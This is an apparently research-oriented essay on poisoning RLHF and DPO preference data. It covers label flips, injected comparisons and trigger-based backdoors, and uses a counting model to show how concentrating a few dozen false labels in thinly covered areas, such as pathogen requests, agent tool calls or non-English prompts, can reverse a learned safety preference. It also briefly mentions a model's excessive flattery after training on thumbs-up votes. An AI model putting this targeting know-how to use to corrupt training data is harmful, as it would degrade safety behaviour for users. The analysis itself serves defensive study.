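# Poisoned comparisons in thinly covered preference data

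## Preference comparisons, reward models and poisoned labels

Companies train chat models partly on comparisons. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. People supply many of the labels, and AI models supply others. Training on a large set of comparisons makes a language model more likely to produce the kind of response labeled better. Preference poisoning means deliberately corrupting some comparisons to change what the model learns, for example so that it praises a brand or helps with a request it should refuse.

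Developers rely on comparisons because they cannot write a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that it is also much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a dataset of comparisons covers some subjects far more thickly than others. An attacker who can corrupt only a few comparisons might do best to put them where honest ones are rare, perhaps on one kind of dangerous request or on a situation that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) seldom meets. Whether this works best depends on how a single label affects training.

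### One comparison, from the annotator to the score

Suppose a prompt asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Response A is a refusal, and response B starts to help. An annotator marks A as better, which adds one item to the dataset.

Annotators often rank more than two responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can produce 36 false comparisons. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so a long ranking carried no more total weight than a short one. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a false label does not stand out much from ordinary disagreement.

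What counts as a false label also depends on the instructions. In 2022 the InstructGPT team prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, even when a request was potentially harmful. It asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. An honest annotator following the training instructions might have preferred response B. The rest of the example assumes that the developer wants a refusal.

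The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model is a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that A beats B to the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

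Equal scores give the refusal a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 for the refusal raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

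$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the refusal already leads by 3, an honest label costs about 0.05. Reverse the label and the same pair costs about 3.05. Training lowers that cost by pushing the refusal's score down and the helpful response's score up, and other comparisons on similar prompts push back. The loss has no term for who supplied a label or why.

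### From the score to the finished model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to imitate good responses written by people. Second, they collect comparisons and train the reward model on them. Third, they take a further set of prompts with no human labels. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score better. Ouyang's team used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third.

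The policy does not simply maximize the score. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first step, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's responses drift away from that model's. The number $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. The reason for having one is that the reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it saw in training.

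The annotator's label on the pathogen request affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores, which then apply to responses that no person labelled. If enough false labels rank helping above refusing, the third step will reward the policy for helping whenever it receives a prompt of this kind.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the middle step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to one. Turned around, that gives the reward in terms of the policy:

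$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

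Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's current ordering of the pair disagrees more strongly with the label. If the policy's implied rewards already put the refusal ahead by 3, an honest label on that pair gets a weight of about 0.05 and a reversed one gets about 0.95, because the loss function cannot distinguish a reversed label from a real mistake by the policy. The reward model's loss behaves the same way. The imbalance shrinks as the policy shifts toward the reversed label, so one reversed label does not necessarily keep outweighing twenty honest ones.

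### Label flips, injected comparisons and backdoors

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defines two ways an attacker can corrupt comparisons. A label flip reverses the label on a comparison already in the dataset. An injected comparison is a new item that the attacker writes and adds. Flips leave the dataset the same size and confine the attacker to prompts and responses that someone else chose. This matters a good deal for thinly covered areas, because an attacker who can only flip labels can corrupt at most twelve comparisons on a subject if the dataset holds twelve, and none if it holds none. An attacker who can inject comparisons isn't limited by the number already in the dataset.

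Both methods have worked in experiments on real preference data, though on small models by today's standards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, to make a 7-billion-parameter model write longer answers. They chose pairs where the rejected response was much longer and a clean reward model gave both responses similar scores. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test prompts. When they chose the same number of flips at random from the pairs with a longer rejected response, the figure was 57%. The choice of labels therefore affected how well the attack worked, even with the same number of flips, although they selected pairs by length and quality, not by how well the data covered a subject.

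Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, injected new comparisons instead. The preferred response in each mentioned a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or hostile light. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, a reward model trained on clean data scored such a response above the original preferred one 22% of the time, which rose to 88% after poisoning. The model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

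Either method can produce a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input has some feature, called the trigger. Wang and his co-authors made one with flips alone. They restricted the flips to questions with the word "How", and the resulting model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70% of prompts that began with "How", compared with 54% of other prompts. The attacks on brand sentiment had no trigger.

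Some wrong labels are accidental. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes deliberate flips from random noise, which comes from annotators' errors and limited expertise. Random errors are scattered across a dataset, whereas an attacker can choose which labels to flip.

### Count, rate and local share

There are three ways to state how much poison a dataset contains, and they can differ by orders of magnitude. Imagine a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 concern requests about pathogens. An attacker flips 50 of those 200. The poison count, the plain number of corrupted items, is 50. The poison rate, their share of the whole dataset, is 0.05%. The local share, their share of the items in that one area, is 25%. Small changes to the attack or the dataset pull the three apart:

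| Attack | Poison count | Poison rate | Local share among pathogen comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flips among the 200 pathogen comparisons | 50 | 0.05% | 25% |
| 50 flips at random across the dataset | 50 | 0.05% | most likely 0% |
| 50 injected pathogen comparisons | 50 | 0.05% | 20% |
| 50 flips among the same 200, in a dataset of 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% | 25% |

The last row is worrying because a developer who adds 900,000 comparisons on cooking and spreadsheets cuts the poison rate to a tenth without adding any honest labels about pathogens.

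Papers on these attacks mostly report the poisoning rate, which can mislead even if we ignore which areas of the data are poisoned. Baumgärtner's team injected 3,500 comparisons into the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1%) and 2,000 into part of HH-RLHF (4.6%), so the attack with more poisoned comparisons had the lower rate. For the Stanford experiment, they also added 2,000 of the planted responses to the supervised fine-tuning data, where these made up 5.1%, so a single attack had two rates.

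It is also unclear how to define the "area". That experiment drew its prompts at random from the dataset, so the poison was spread thinly across subjects. But honest comparisons in which one response praises Pfizer were presumably rare, so the poisoned share of all comparisons with such a response may have been very high. The paper does not report that share. We can make a rough estimate for Wang's backdoor. "How" questions made up less than a quarter of the data, so if the budget was again 5% of all comparisons, the attack flipped more than a fifth of the labels on those questions.

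### Who can write or alter comparisons

Paid contractors have the most direct access, and there are far more of them than in 2022. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies in real conversations. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review. A week later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

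The second article is mainly about how hard it is to supervise so many people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, yet one said of colleagues caught doing so that "in a group of thousands there are tons". Other contractors review the work. Their instructions ban AI detection tools as unreliable, so they have to judge from the overall pattern, with clues like repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. Pasting in a chatbot's answer isn't poisoning, because people who do it want to save effort and have no particular behaviour in mind for the finished model. But if reviewers struggle to tell whether a person wrote a comment, a wrong label with nothing odd about its style should be even harder to catch.

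A company can rarely check every comparison. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can judge an annotator only from a sample of the work. If a company checked one comparison in a hundred at random, it would expect to see two of the 200 pathogen comparisons in the example above.

Companies often get comparisons from contractors through a data vendor. Lambert describes contracts that deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, with a good part of the early batches thrown away for poor quality. AI models also label comparisons, and whoever writes their instructions can alter many labels at once. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

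Ordinary users have a more limited way to influence training, through the feedback they give in chat applications. Many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or ask which of two responses is better. Some companies use this feedback only to evaluate models, but it is sometimes used in training. OpenAI explains in *expanding on sycophancy* that its April 25, 2025 update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which may have contributed to the model's excessive flattery. That effect was accidental, but users can also manipulate a model deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model using only prompts and votes.

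Anyone who publishes a preference dataset can put whatever they like in it, and because comparisons are expensive to collect, developers reuse what is freely available. The Stanford dataset takes its labels from Reddit votes, so its annotators are Reddit users, most of whom did not know they were labelling anything. Outsiders can inspect public datasets, but according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Finally, a platform that runs RLHF for a customer handles the entire dataset, and *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) showed that a malicious platform could selectively alter the part that matched its target.

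These people differ in how well they could target a thinly covered area. A contractor usually labels whatever comes up and may wait a long time for a request about pathogens. A user can choose the subject but not the wording of the responses. A dataset's author controls both, and a platform can search all the data it holds.

A search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning the preference data of a deployed model, but the search was limited and such an attack could easily go unnoticed. The closest is an anecdote from a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and told Cox anonymously that they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, to sabotage training. Nobody measured the effect, and the contractor doubted it was large, since "hundreds of other people" were also rating responses. That is probably right for common kinds of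 prompts, where honest labels would far outnumber the false ones. But a rare and dangerous request might have only a handful of other labels, or none, so the same number of false labels might do more damage there.

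## How much preference data covers dangerous requests and agent actions

Rare, dangerous requests are a good target for an attacker only if honest labels on them are scarce. Public datasets, which allow a partial check, contain tens of thousands of comparisons on dangerous requests overall, but far fewer on some hazards, languages and agent situations.

### Four senses of thin coverage

Coverage can be thin in four ways. The simplest is a small number of comparisons, like the 200 on pathogens in the earlier example. A dataset can also have many comparisons but few distinct prompts. Ranking nine responses to one prompt yields 36 comparisons, so six prompts about pathogens yield 216. A prompt may also have too few annotators to outvote a careless or dishonest one. Finally, the policy may produce responses unlike any that annotators compared. A thousand comparisons of flat refusals with eager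 help do not determine how the reward model will score a response that opens with a warning and then helps.

Thin coverage may cause problems even without an attacker. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training loss is an average over the dataset, so an underrepresented kind of task gets little weight however clean its comparisons are. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases get little training signal and make overconfident, inconsistent predictions. Liu proposes a bound on the error in rare cases, with one term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rare training examples. With 100 examples, that term would be ten times as large as with 10,000. But this is a position paper with no measurements, so the bound is only a hypothesis.

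### What safety datasets contain

PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the public safety datasets in the poisoning experiments above, vary in size by version. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 comparisons, less than a tenth of the number in the RLHFPoison experiment. It gives the size of HH-RLHF as about 160,000 comparisons.

These totals overstate how much the data can teach a model about refusing. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took 92,840 raw comparisons from the two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, classify each response as safe or unsafe. Only 10,931 comparisons (11.8%) set a safe response above an unsafe one. Their percentages also let us work out what the rest contained:

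| Preferred response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452) | HH-RLHF (49,388) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The two datasets fall short for different reasons. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators marked the safer of two responses, and usually both were harmful. When both are harmful, the comparison shows which is worse, but not that a refusal would be better than either. In HH-RLHF, the label often reflects helpfulness, and many prompts are presumably ordinary requests that neither response answered dangerously.

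So most of the discarded comparisons were not mislabelled. Real reversals make up a tiny share of all the data, but a much larger share of the comparisons between a safe response and an unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, the unsafe response is marked as better in nearly a fifth of these comparisons (about 900 of 4,900). The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF is about 2%. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the annotator chose a cheerful "Sure" over a refusal. As with the InstructGPT labels, the annotator may have been following instructions to reward helpfulness.

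Some of the apparent reversals will be mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a separate set of 200 responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called a response safe that people had called unsafe. Three other AI judges agreed with people on 82% to 91%, so a different judge would have kept a different set of comparisons.

All this reduces a developer's effective coverage. At PKU-SafeRLHF's rate, only 32 of 200 comparisons about pathogens would rank a safe response above an unsafe one. Wrong labels then cancel out some of the right ones. If annotators mislabel a share $e$ of $n$ comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by $n(1-2e)$. At HH-RLHF's error rate, an attacker would have to overcome a lead of about 63 correct labels per 100 such comparisons.

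### Which hazards are rare

Kumar's team also sorted the prompts in the cleaned dataset by type of harm. The counts below are rough because they apply the team's percentages to the 10,931 comparisons. The last column gives the share of test prompts that still drew a harmful response after ordinary DPO training on this data, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models' built-in refusals had been removed before this training.

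| Type of harm | Share of training prompts | Approximate comparisons | Harmful responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 3,000 | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 2,850 | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 1,330 | 8.3% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 1,160 | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 1,090 | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 370 | 32.6% |
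| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 270 | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 230 | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 230 | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 190 | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 140 | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 100 | 0.0% |

These numbers only partly support the premise that coverage is thinnest where mistakes are most dangerous. Malware and child sexual abuse are rare, but physical harm, also a serious category, has more than 1,300 comparisons, and political campaigning, a milder one, has fewer than malware. The categories are also broad. None is specific to pathogens, and the 230 comparisons on malware and cyberattacks have to cover everything from phishing to ransomware, so any one technique might have only a few.

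The models behaved worse in the rare categories. Their harmful response rate was 29.7% in categories with under 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% in the others. But the rate was zero for child sexual abuse, the rarest category, and 21.6% for illegal activity, one of the most common. Good behaviour can evidently carry over from other categories or survive from earlier training, so a low prompt count doesn't prove that a model has learned little about a hazard.

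### General datasets and languages

Developers also train on general-purpose datasets, where safety is not the main focus. Djuhera and colleagues used AI models to label every comparison in five open datasets of this kind, the largest of which, TuluDPO, has 272,898 comparisons. One of the five contains only code. In the other four, finding information was by far the most common task, making up 38% to 51% of comparisons. None of the study's twelve task categories is specific to tool use or dangerous requests, so the breakdown doesn't show how many comparisons involve either.

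The labelling model also gave the items a separate safety label, and rated 95% to 98% of them safe. The remaining share is small, but even 2% of TuluDPO would be more than 5,000 comparisons. It is also only a rough guide to the number of dangerous requests, because a classifier might well rate a dangerous request with a polite refusal as safe.

The gap is clearer for languages other than English. Most of the datasets are 96% to 99% English, and TuluDPO's 12% in other languages is mainly French and German. UltraFeedback, another of the five, has just over 60,000 prompts. If 1% to 4% of its prompts are in other languages, and 2% to 5% of that group are unsafe, it has between 12 and 120 unsafe non-English prompts across all languages and hazards. Someone could probably find a dangerous request with no honest labels by translating one from English.

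Label quality is doubtful here too. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model disagreed with the recorded preference in 20% to 30% of cases. Some pairs are nearly tied and the reward model makes its own mistakes, so this isn't an error rate. Still, with this much disagreement, a few wrong labels in a small area of the data would hardly look unusual.

### Comparisons for agents

Preference data for agents can compare two tool calls or two trajectories, which are whole sequences of actions and results. Such data used to be scarce, but overall it no longer is. In November 2026 Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, released 4,515,503 comparisons of tool calls. By their count, the largest earlier collection had about 459,000. A year before, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, had assembled 30,000 from seven public datasets covering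 subjects such as flights, retail and finance.

TOUMAII is a huge dataset, but it has no comparisons where the right decision is to call no tool. The preferred response in each comparison is one or more tool calls from an existing conversation, and the rejected response is a small model's different attempt at the same step. A response that calls no tool can therefore only be the rejected one.

This had a measurable effect even without an attacker. Pötzsch and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four separate samples of up to 50,000 comparisons, using a mixture of DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy at recognizing when no available tool suited the request fell from 76% to between 66% and 69%. Training on the earlier collection left it at 75% to 78%. The test covered irrelevant tools, not dangerous ones, but safety also often requires an agent to decide not to act.

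The labels in both TOUMAII and Li's dataset come from rules that compare a tool call's name and arguments with a reference answer. In one TOUMAII comparison, a call with the currency "USD" loses to the same call with "usd". Rules like this can label millions of comparisons without any of them indicating whether the call was safe to make.

Comparisons that do bear on safety come from far fewer situations. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) built some from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks. Most are legitimate requests that carry a risk, such as raising a patient's dose of a drug when the user has not given the new amount. Plaut ran 27 models on every task, which produced 3,888 trajectories, and had two models score them for safety. Half the tasks were for training. Those 72 tasks are very few prompts, though with 27 trajectories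 each they allow ample comparisons, up to 25,272 before Plaut dropped the pairs with similar scores.

Even so, DPO on those 72 tasks made four open models much safer on the other 72. A few dozen well-chosen prompts can evidently change an agent's behaviour a lot, and this presumably holds for attackers as well as developers. Before this training, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested had scored poorly on safety, including four that their developers had already safety-trained. For those four, learning to refuse requests in chat apparently did not carry over to actions.

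Another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, is broader, with roughly 2,000 tasks across 8 kinds of risk and 349 simulated environments. That averages about 250 tasks per kind of risk but fewer than six per environment, so whether coverage looks thin depends on whether one counts by risk or by environment. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training agents on this benchmark with an AI judge that compares trajectories.

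Developers often teach agents through demonstrations rather than comparisons, so having few comparisons doesn't necessarily mean little safety training. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports 28,705 safe trajectories generated for supervised fine-tuning. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes AgentAlign, a training set with 4,956 harmful instructions for teaching refusal. For general tool use, *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also reports far more demonstrations (30,395) than comparisons (1,150, drawn from 1,049 distinct contexts). Such a project may have few honest comparisons to counteract a poisoned one, but the poisoned comparison still has to change behaviour that the model learned from thousands of demonstrations.

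Human labels are the scarcest part of agent data, because someone has to read or watch a whole trajectory to judge it. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating computers, three people labelled each trajectory, and the annotation and checking took about 800 hours. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues relied mainly on AI judges for their benchmark of agent trajectories, with three scoring each one. Two people then checked a sample, which included only 51 comparisons about refusing unsafe requests. They agreed more often on refusals than on any other kind of task, so scarce safety labels are not necessarily of poor quality.

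That team also chose not to add more of the rare refusal cases. They found that forcing the data to be balanced tended to add artificial examples with little to learn from. Anyone who proposes to fix thin coverage by collecting more comparisons has to deal with this problem.

### What developers keep private

These figures are not enough to determine what the leading companies train on. Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their comparisons, according to Djuhera and colleagues, and the InstructGPT figures from 2022 are weak evidence about current models.

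Outsiders can't tell how many comparisons a company has on pathogens or on agents with access to a payment system, how many distinct prompts those comparisons came from, how many annotators saw each prompt, or how often the annotators were wrong. Testing the finished model doesn't reveal these numbers either. The models in Kumar's experiment gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse after training on about 100 comparisons, and an outsider testing them could easily have guessed that they were trained on thousands.

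Private preference data could have much better coverage than public data, because companies have money, real conversations to draw on and strong reasons to collect data on the worst hazards. They seem less likely to keep up with every new tool and combination of tools that an agent might use. An outside attacker, like an outside researcher, would have to guess which areas are thinly covered.

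## How many false labels reverse a learned preference

Corrupting a thinly covered area takes fewer false labels than corrupting a well-covered one. A toy model gives a rough illustration of how many fewer. It assumes that the reward model learns about each area separately, and it leaves out whatever the language model learned before it was trained on any comparisons.

### A counting model

Suppose an area, such as requests about pathogens, has $n$ honest comparisons between a safe response and an unsafe one. A fraction $q$ of the labels favour the safe response. The reward model has one number to learn here, the gap $g$ between the safe response's score and the unsafe one's. An attacker injects $k$ comparisons that mark the unsafe response as better. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the area then adds

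$$-nq\,\log\sigma(g)\;-\;\big(n(1-q)+k\big)\log\sigma(-g)$$

to the total. This is lowest when the predicted probability that the safe response wins, $\sigma(g)$, equals the share of labels that favour it, $nq/(n+k)$. Solving for the gap gives

$$g=\ln\frac{nq}{n(1-q)+k}$$

The gap turns negative, and the unsafe response scores higher, once $k$ exceeds $n(2q-1)$, the number of correct honest labels minus the number of wrong ones. An attacker who flips existing labels needs only half as many, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one.

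The table is for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons in which 90% of the honest labels in every area are correct. It shows how many false labels bring each area to a tie, after which one more reverses the preference.

| | Area of 20,000 comparisons | Area of 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Injected comparisons | 16,000 | 40 |
| Local share after injection | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Poison rate after injection | 13.8% | 0.04% |
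| Label flips | 8,000 | 20 |
| Local share after flips | 40% | 40% |
| Poison rate after flips | 8% | 0.02% |

Reversing the preference takes the same share of false labels in both areas, so honest comparisons in the small area are no more fragile than those in the large one. The small area is easier to attack only because 44% of its labels is a small number. A defence that guarantees fewer than 1% of all comparisons are false would therefore prevent a reversal in the large area but would hardly hinder an attack on the small one.

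An attacker may not need a full reversal. In the area with 50 comparisons, ten injected comparisons cut the modelled probability that the safe response wins from 90% to 75%. Cutting it to 10%, which fully reverses the honest preference, takes 400 in total. The earliest false labels lower the gap most. The first lowers it by about 0.18 in the small area and about 0.0005 in the large one.

### Near-ties and random errors

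The lead $n(2q-1)$ depends on both the number of honest labels and how lopsided they are. If only 50.1% of the labels in the large area were correct, its lead would be 40, and reversing it would take only as many false labels as reversing the area with 50 labels. Disputed questions can therefore be easy targets even when a dataset covers them heavily.

A real example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The second-placed model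 had taken part in more matchups than any other on the site, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert annotators, has about a seventeenth as many votes, but changing its top model required removing 92 of them. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more sensitive where the models' scores were closer. They removed leaderboard votes rather than flipping labels in a reward model's training data, but the loss function is the same. The result suggests that the number of comparisons alone doesn't determine how vulnerable an area is. For flagrantly dangerous requests, honest labels should strongly favor one side, but at HH-RLHF's error rate, 32 injected comparisons would reverse the learned preference in an area of 50 comparisons.

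If a share $e$ of all labels flips at random, rather than in a concentrated attack, every area's expected lead is multiplied by $1-2e$ and stays positive until half the labels have flipped. The damage should therefore be gradual, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found this on real preference data. It compared models trained by DPO on randomly flipped labels with a model trained by DPO on the original ones, where a win rate of 50% means equally good. Their win rate was 45.9% with a tenth of the labels flipped and 34.5% with three tenths flipped. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can eliminate the lead in the counting model's small area by flipping 0.02% of all labels.

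Even random errors do more harm in very thin areas, because most of a small set of labels can be wrong by chance. Suppose an area has five comparisons and each honest label is correct with probability 0.9. The majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If 30% of labels are then flipped at random, each label is correct with probability 0.66 and the majority is wrong 22% of the time. With 20,000 comparisons, the chance of a wrong majority would still be practically zero.

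### What protects a thin area

The counting model's weakest assumption is that labels in one area don't affect the preference learned in another. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons that favor refusing requests about weapons, fraud and drugs will probably score refusals about pathogens well too. At the extreme, it might learn a single score gap between refusing and complying for all dangerous requests. If it learned that gap from 5,000 comparisons with 90% of labels correct, adding 41 false labels about pathogens would lower the gap only from 2.20 to 2.12, and reversing it would take more than 4,000.

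Real reward models lie somewhere in between, and a small change to the model can represent this. Suppose that other data and earlier training suggest a gap of $g_0$ for the area, and that training adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(g-g_0)^2$ to the summed loss for departing from it. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model resists treating the area as an exception. The preference now reverses when

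$$k > n(2q-1) + 2\lambda g_0$$

so the protection acts exactly like $2\lambda g_0$ extra correct labels. With $g_0=2.2$ and $\lambda=10$, that is 44 labels. The area of 50 would then need 84 injections to reach a tie, as many as an unprotected area of 105. We can call 105 the area's effective coverage: the number of honest comparisons, of the same quality, that would resist an attack equally well without any help from elsewhere.

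The formula also shows that a penalty pulling the gap toward zero shrinks every learned preference without changing the threshold. Regularization protects an area only if it pulls the gap toward the right answer. If an area has no honest comparisons and $g_0$ is zero, one false label sets the direction of the learned preference. Without any penalty, that label would push the gap toward minus infinity, since nothing in the data opposes it. If $g_0$ is negative, as it might be for a model trained mainly to be helpful, the unsafe response is ahead before the attacker adds any labels.

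The experiments in the previous section suggest that $g_0$ varies greatly between areas. It was presumably high for child sexual abuse in the models that Kumar and colleagues trained, and low for actions with tools in Plaut's tests of agents. Agent situations may be thin in both senses, having few comparisons of their own and gaining little protection from comparisons in other areas.

Pretrained knowledge protects the policy a second time, even after the reward model has gone wrong. The best policy under the usual objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a reversed reward changes which response the policy prefers only if it outweighs those probabilities. Suppose the reference model refuses pathogen requests 99 times for every time it helps. For the trained policy to help more often than it refuses, the unsafe response's reward must exceed the refusal's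 by more than $\beta\ln 99$. With $\beta=0.1$, that gap is 0.46, and an attacker needs 67 injected comparisons instead of 41 in the unprotected area with 50 comparisons. With $\beta=1$, the attacker needs 4,451. The protection from a careful reference model therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model.

### Frequency and severity

If users ask about each subject in the same proportions as the dataset, thin coverage alone doesn't let an attacker affect more conversations per false label. A thinly covered subject takes fewer false labels to reverse, but it also comes up less often. Reversing the preference in an area with 20,000 comparisons takes 16,001 injected comparisons and affects 20% of conversations. Reversing it in an area with 50 comparisons takes 41 and affects 0.05%. Both come to about 12 conversations per million for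 each false label.

More generally, let $f$ be an area's share of real use, $p$ its share of the training data, and $s$ the harm from one bad response. The harm per false label is then proportional to

$$\frac{f}{p}\cdot\frac{s}{2q-1}$$

A false label does more harm in an area where use has grown faster than the data, where responses can be unusually harmful, or where honest labels are split. Severity probably matters most for pathogens. If one harmful answer about pathogens is a thousand times as bad as one in the large area, each false label does about a thousand times as much harm. For agents, the ratio $f/p$ may matter more, because a tool released after the comparisons were collected could be used every day and be almost absent from the data.

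The number of false labels an attacker can add can matter more than the effect per label. A contractor who can slip in 100 false comparisons could reverse the learned preference in the small area, but in the large one the same 100 would lower the probability of a correct preference only from 90% to 89.6%. How often users ask about an area also matters less to an attacker who plans to ask about it themselves, such as someone who wants help with a pathogen and needs to ask only once.

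The calculation assumes that all the harm comes from the chosen area. A false label that also changes behaviour elsewhere would do more harm or be easier to notice.

### Corruption divided by coverage

The counting model assumes a particular way of training. Could a cleverer method escape the problem? Part of the answer comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of actions and their rewards and cannot try anything out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below the order of

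$$d\,H\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted fraction of the data, $H$ is the number of steps in a task and $d$ is the number of features that describe situations and actions. The error is the reward the learned policy loses compared with the best one. The data are numerical rewards, not comparisons, but the proof uses exactly the strategy in question here. In a simple problem with $d$ separate situation–action pairs, at least one pair must have no more than $1/d$ of the data. The attacker spends the whole budget on that pair, which raises the local share to as much as $d\varepsilon$. With 1,000 pairs, someone who controls 0.1% of the records may be able to rewrite everything recorded about one of them.

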